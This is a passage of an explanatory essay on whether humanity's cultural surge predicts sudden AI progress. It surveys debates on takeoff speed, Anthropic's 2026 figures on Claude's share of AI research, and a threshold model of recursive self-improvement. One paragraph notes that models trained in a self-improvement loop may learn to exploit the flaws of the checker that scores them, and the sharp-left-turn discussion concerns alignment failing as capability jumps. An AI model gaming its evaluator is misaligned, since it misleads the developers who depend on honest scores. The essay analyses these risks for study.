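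Natural selection could eventually respond, because people who strongly want children, and not just sex, will leave more descendants, and any genes that contribute to that wish should become more common. Cannell expects this to correct any serious decline. But this correction would take many generations under similar conditions, and ideas about the right number of children can change within a single generation.

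## Does the human surge tell us how AI capability will grow?

The human surge shows that capability can grow very quickly once knowledge starts to accumulate, but it is weak evidence that AI will make a similar jump. Early humans had to build their knowledge from almost nothing, whereas language models learn from what people have already written. AI progress could still accelerate because AI systems now do part of the research that improves them. One 2026 estimate suggests that this feedback is getting stronger but cannot yet keep progress accelerating by itself.

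### From chimpanzees to humans

A common argument for sudden AI progress compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but people have been to the Moon. If a modest change in brains produced such a vast change in power, a modest improvement in an AI system might do the same. Developers can also triple the computing they use for training far faster than natural selection tripled the brain, so an AI might go from well below human ability to far above it very quickly.

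But much of the gap in power opened up long after brains had reached roughly their present size. People 100,000 years ago had no farms, engines or science. A human brain was therefore not enough to produce these things, though it was necessary, since no chimpanzee raised in a human home has learned algebra.

Recent AI progress also gives some idea of what a tripling does. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about six triplings in efficiency, not counting any growth in computing power. AI improved enormously in those years, but over many successive models rather than in one leap. Someone who expects a jump can reply that it will come only at a level AI has not yet reached.

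### Starting with the library

Better learning brought early humans little benefit until there was more knowledge to learn. Even the early, weak language models had a huge collection of human writing to learn from, so any improvement in their ability to use it showed up at once. On this view, AI progress should be smoother than the human surge, because the knowledge does not have to accumulate as the models improve.

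This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to acquire culture suddenly, but it doesn't rule out other sudden gains in capability. Someone who can't follow a textbook's argument gets little from it, and a small improvement might similarly let a model learn much more from the same texts. A model that has learned most of what people know would also have to start making discoveries, and we can't tell from human history how fast it would make them.

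In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding goes further, arguing that humans gained symbolic language and cumulative technology, which chimpanzees lack, and that going from none to some can happen only once. He also thinks people underestimate the range of human ability. In chess, for example, a beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest human rating ever is 2,882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. The gap between a beginner and the best human player is therefore more than three times the gap between that player and perfect play.

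Chess may be a misleading example because nobody can do better than perfect play, while science may have far more room for improvement beyond the best humans. Vinding's "none" is also too strong, given the evidence of limited accumulation in other animals. And AI could bring firsts of its own, such as copying everything one system knows into a thousand others, which no human has ever been able to do with other minds.

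### What was natural selection selecting for?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and reproduced, and that being good at technology, science or culture did little to help them do so. Selection doesn't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even if their group gains a lot. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, but that selection didn't favour.

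Christiano thinks progress is usually steady on whatever a process selects for, but can be abrupt on everything else. A farmer who has always bred sheep for wool gets slightly more wool each generation. If she starts breeding them for milk, the yield may rise quickly at first, because nobody has yet made the easy improvements. AI developers have wanted useful systems from the start, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow fairly smoothly.

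The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He gives three possible explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, with a rough probability that each is the most important:

1. The skills are not very useful to animals without human-level general and social abilities (40%).
2. Natural selection does not directly favour the skills in such animals (45%).
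3. The skills are too complex for such animals to evolve (15%).

Christiano's argument works best if evolution did not select directly for cultural skills. Language, for instance, needs a speaker and a listener who has some reason to trust what she hears. But Ngo points out that animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation by helping relatives first, and culture could have started the same way. If cultural skills instead become useful, or possible to acquire, only above some level of general ability, AI might also improve abruptly when it reaches that level, even though its developers had wanted those skills all along.

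Muthukrishna's simulations suggest another explanation, that other animals had too little knowledge worth copying. If that was their main obstacle, it supports the cultural reply, because language models do not have this shortage.

Christiano's argument also requires developers to find simple, powerful improvements as they go, and Ngo doubts that they will. For example, AI researchers dismissed neural networks for a long time after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them. AI developers also understand the details of their systems less well than other engineers understand theirs, because an automatic training process sets most of those details. If an overlooked idea works better with more computing power, finding it late will produce a bigger jump than finding it early.

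Ngo gave a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that people will continually pursue all such changes in AI. If Christiano's argument depends on both claims and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of succeeding. A commenter did a similar calculation and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress. Ngo replied that a rebuttal of a rebuttal about one analogy should not change anyone's overall view very much.

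Another commenter objected that what developers select for matters more than how skilled they are. Even clumsy developers would see fairly steady gains if they kept choosing whichever system was most useful. An animal has to manage everything on its own, but people can do the parts of a job that an AI does badly, so a system with serious gaps can still be valuable. Ngo himself mentions that people can fill these gaps, and it is a good reason to expect economic usefulness to grow more smoothly than the underlying abilities.

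### Is there a similar bottleneck in AI training?

Pope attributes the human surge to culture, which preserved what brains learned, and argues that AI training has no comparable bottleneck. To create one, a developer would have to build one learning process inside another, give the inner process billions of times as much computing as the outer one, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this, because it is a poor way to make a system more capable. He cites a method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing in its inner loop as in its outer loop. Researchers later removed almost all of the inner loop and got about the same performance.

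Developers train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses far more computing than the one before. If each used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest, so reusing their training would save little.

He accepts that AI could still improve very fast if AI systems contributed to AI research or sought out training data that gave them new skills. For example, they could gather and analyse biological data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either process to cause a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects that there would be more time for experiments, and that the AI would improve only in areas where it gets new data.

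One reader replied that humans had a second surge after they took up farming, when culture had already been accumulating for a long time. If large, dense populations can cause a surge by themselves, running huge numbers of AI systems together might cause one too, even without the bottleneck Pope describes.

### Are Pope's exceptions just culture again?

In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks AI that does AI research is like people working out how to train other people, and AI that seeks training data is like people preparing lessons for their children. Pope himself says these human processes caused the surge. Mowshowitz also asks why the AI speed-up should be smaller than the human one. If an AI could do a human researcher's job, developers could run many fast copies of it, and research might speed up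 by orders of magnitude.

Pope answered that AI research resembles culture only slightly and data gathering does so moderately, but that resemblance is the wrong test. He thinks we should instead work out what caused the human surge and then check whether the same causes would have the same effects in AI. He argues that human evolution was bound to produce a surge once culture could accumulate, so the surge is no evidence of a general tendency that would also affect AI.

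This part of the dispute depends on how likely the human surge would have been if learning systems had no general tendency to surge. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that this tendency exists, and suppose it would have made the human surge certain. The less likely the surge would have been without the tendency, the more human history should raise that estimate.

| Chance of a human surge without a general tendency | Belief in a general tendency after learning of the surge |
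|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 71% |

Pope's position is close to the top row. Mowshowitz thinks the chance was lower, and says that if human capability had grown gradually over millions of years, it would be crazy not to expect something different from AI. Pope's account does not explain why only humans crossed the threshold, so putting the chance at 100% seems overconfident. But whatever else let humans cross it may have been specific to apes and savannahs, with no equivalent in AI. If so, we can learn little about AI from the surge, even if it was unlikely.

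Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about alignment. Pope stresses that fast progress counts as a sharp left turn only if alignment also fails. He pairs each of eight alignment methods with each of 11 recent advances in capability and expects no serious conflict in any of the 88 pairs, though he did not test them. Mowshowitz objects that the worry was always about systems much more capable than those of 2023, so success with the 2023 systems is only slight evidence against it.

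### What has changed since 2023?

According to Mowshowitz, Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that language models could not learn autonomously, unlike humans and the game-playing program AlphaZero. A language model's long-term knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ordinary use doesn't change them. What a model works out during a conversation is lost unless somebody saves it. This is a little like the bottleneck Pope describes in animals, since many copies may solve the same problem and lose the answer each time. But developers can get around this simply, by letting a system keep notes and read them later, or by training its successor on records of its work.

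Saved work helps only if somebody can tell which parts are good. Pope describes a loop in which a model makes many attempts, a checker picks out the better ones, and developers train the next version on them. The loop works for chess, where the rules decide who won, and for mathematical proofs, which a computer can check. It should stall sooner for scientific theories, engineering designs or military strategies, which are much harder to judge. Mowshowitz adds that each new model may learn to exploit the checker's flaws, and that this problem could get worse with every round.

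Leading developers now rely on this kind of learning far more than in 2023, mainly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. They rarely publish how much of their computing power it uses. Its growth brings AI closer to one of Pope's two routes to very fast progress, in which systems improve their own training data. If he is right about checkers, skills that a computer can score should improve fastest.

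Many copies of an AI could also form a kind of collective brain. In the interview *Why Humans Survived and Smarter Species Didn't* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Henrich that AI systems could copy all their knowledge, communicate almost instantly and grow in number without limit. Henrich agreed that AI could greatly expand the collective brain, but worried that it might lose some sources of new ideas, such as the copying mistakes and chance meetings that led to many human inventions. Technology companies, for instance, cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. He also worried that a population of AI systems could be too uniform.

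In Derex and Boyd's experiment, partially connected groups found solutions that fully connected groups missed, which suggests the same risk. The risk is probably manageable, because developers could run different versions and limit how much they share. Henrich said that keeping many variants could also solve a related problem, which is that a faithfully copied practice may stop working when circumstances change.

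### How much AI research does AI do?

In 2023, AI that does AI research was mostly a prediction. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's research and development is done by Claude, its AI system. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but does none of it fully autonomously.

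Anthropic produced these figures itself, with Claude's help. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. The rise since February is large enough to suggest that something has probably changed, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

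The share of work that AI leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. Suppose the 26% took up 26% of everyone's time and Claude reduced that time to zero. The remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

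Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In November the evaluation organisation METR published an outside assessment, which AP (2026) summarises as finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both statements can be true, because extra staff and computing could account for part of the speedup over the year.

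METR had access to internal evidence, which makes its assessment more independent than the company's index. But outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

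### Is the feedback strong enough?

I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human would design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and his co-authors show that it might not, because the remaining improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, even though better AI helps find them.

In their basic model, a 1% improvement in algorithms has two effects on how fast researchers find further improvements. It changes the pace by *x*% directly, and *x* is usually well below 1 because ideas get harder to find. It also makes AI *y*% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by *z*%. With no more people or computing, progress keeps accelerating only if

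*x* + *yz* > 1

Suppose *x* and *y* are both 0.5. If *z* is 0.8, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If *z* is 1.2, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. The earlier model of cultural knowledge has a similar threshold. So the human surge reasonably illustrates how crossing a threshold can greatly change growth, but it gives no information about the values of *x*, *y* and *z* for AI.

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of how capable AI models are. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies research productivity by about 2.4, while a 15% gain multiplies it by about 4.

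The estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and those reports may be wrong. Cunningham's team calls both the data and the model vastly uncertain. They also think the gain per point has been rising, so AI could cross the threshold soon.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion in AI capability. Research could run short of computing power for experiments, good data, or people with the judgement to choose what to try. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person may still have to wait weeks for a training run to finish. AI might also improve quickly at the narrow skills that AI research needs without getting much better at other work. The acceleration could therefore fade, although Cunningham and his co-authors think even a temporary burst would be notable.
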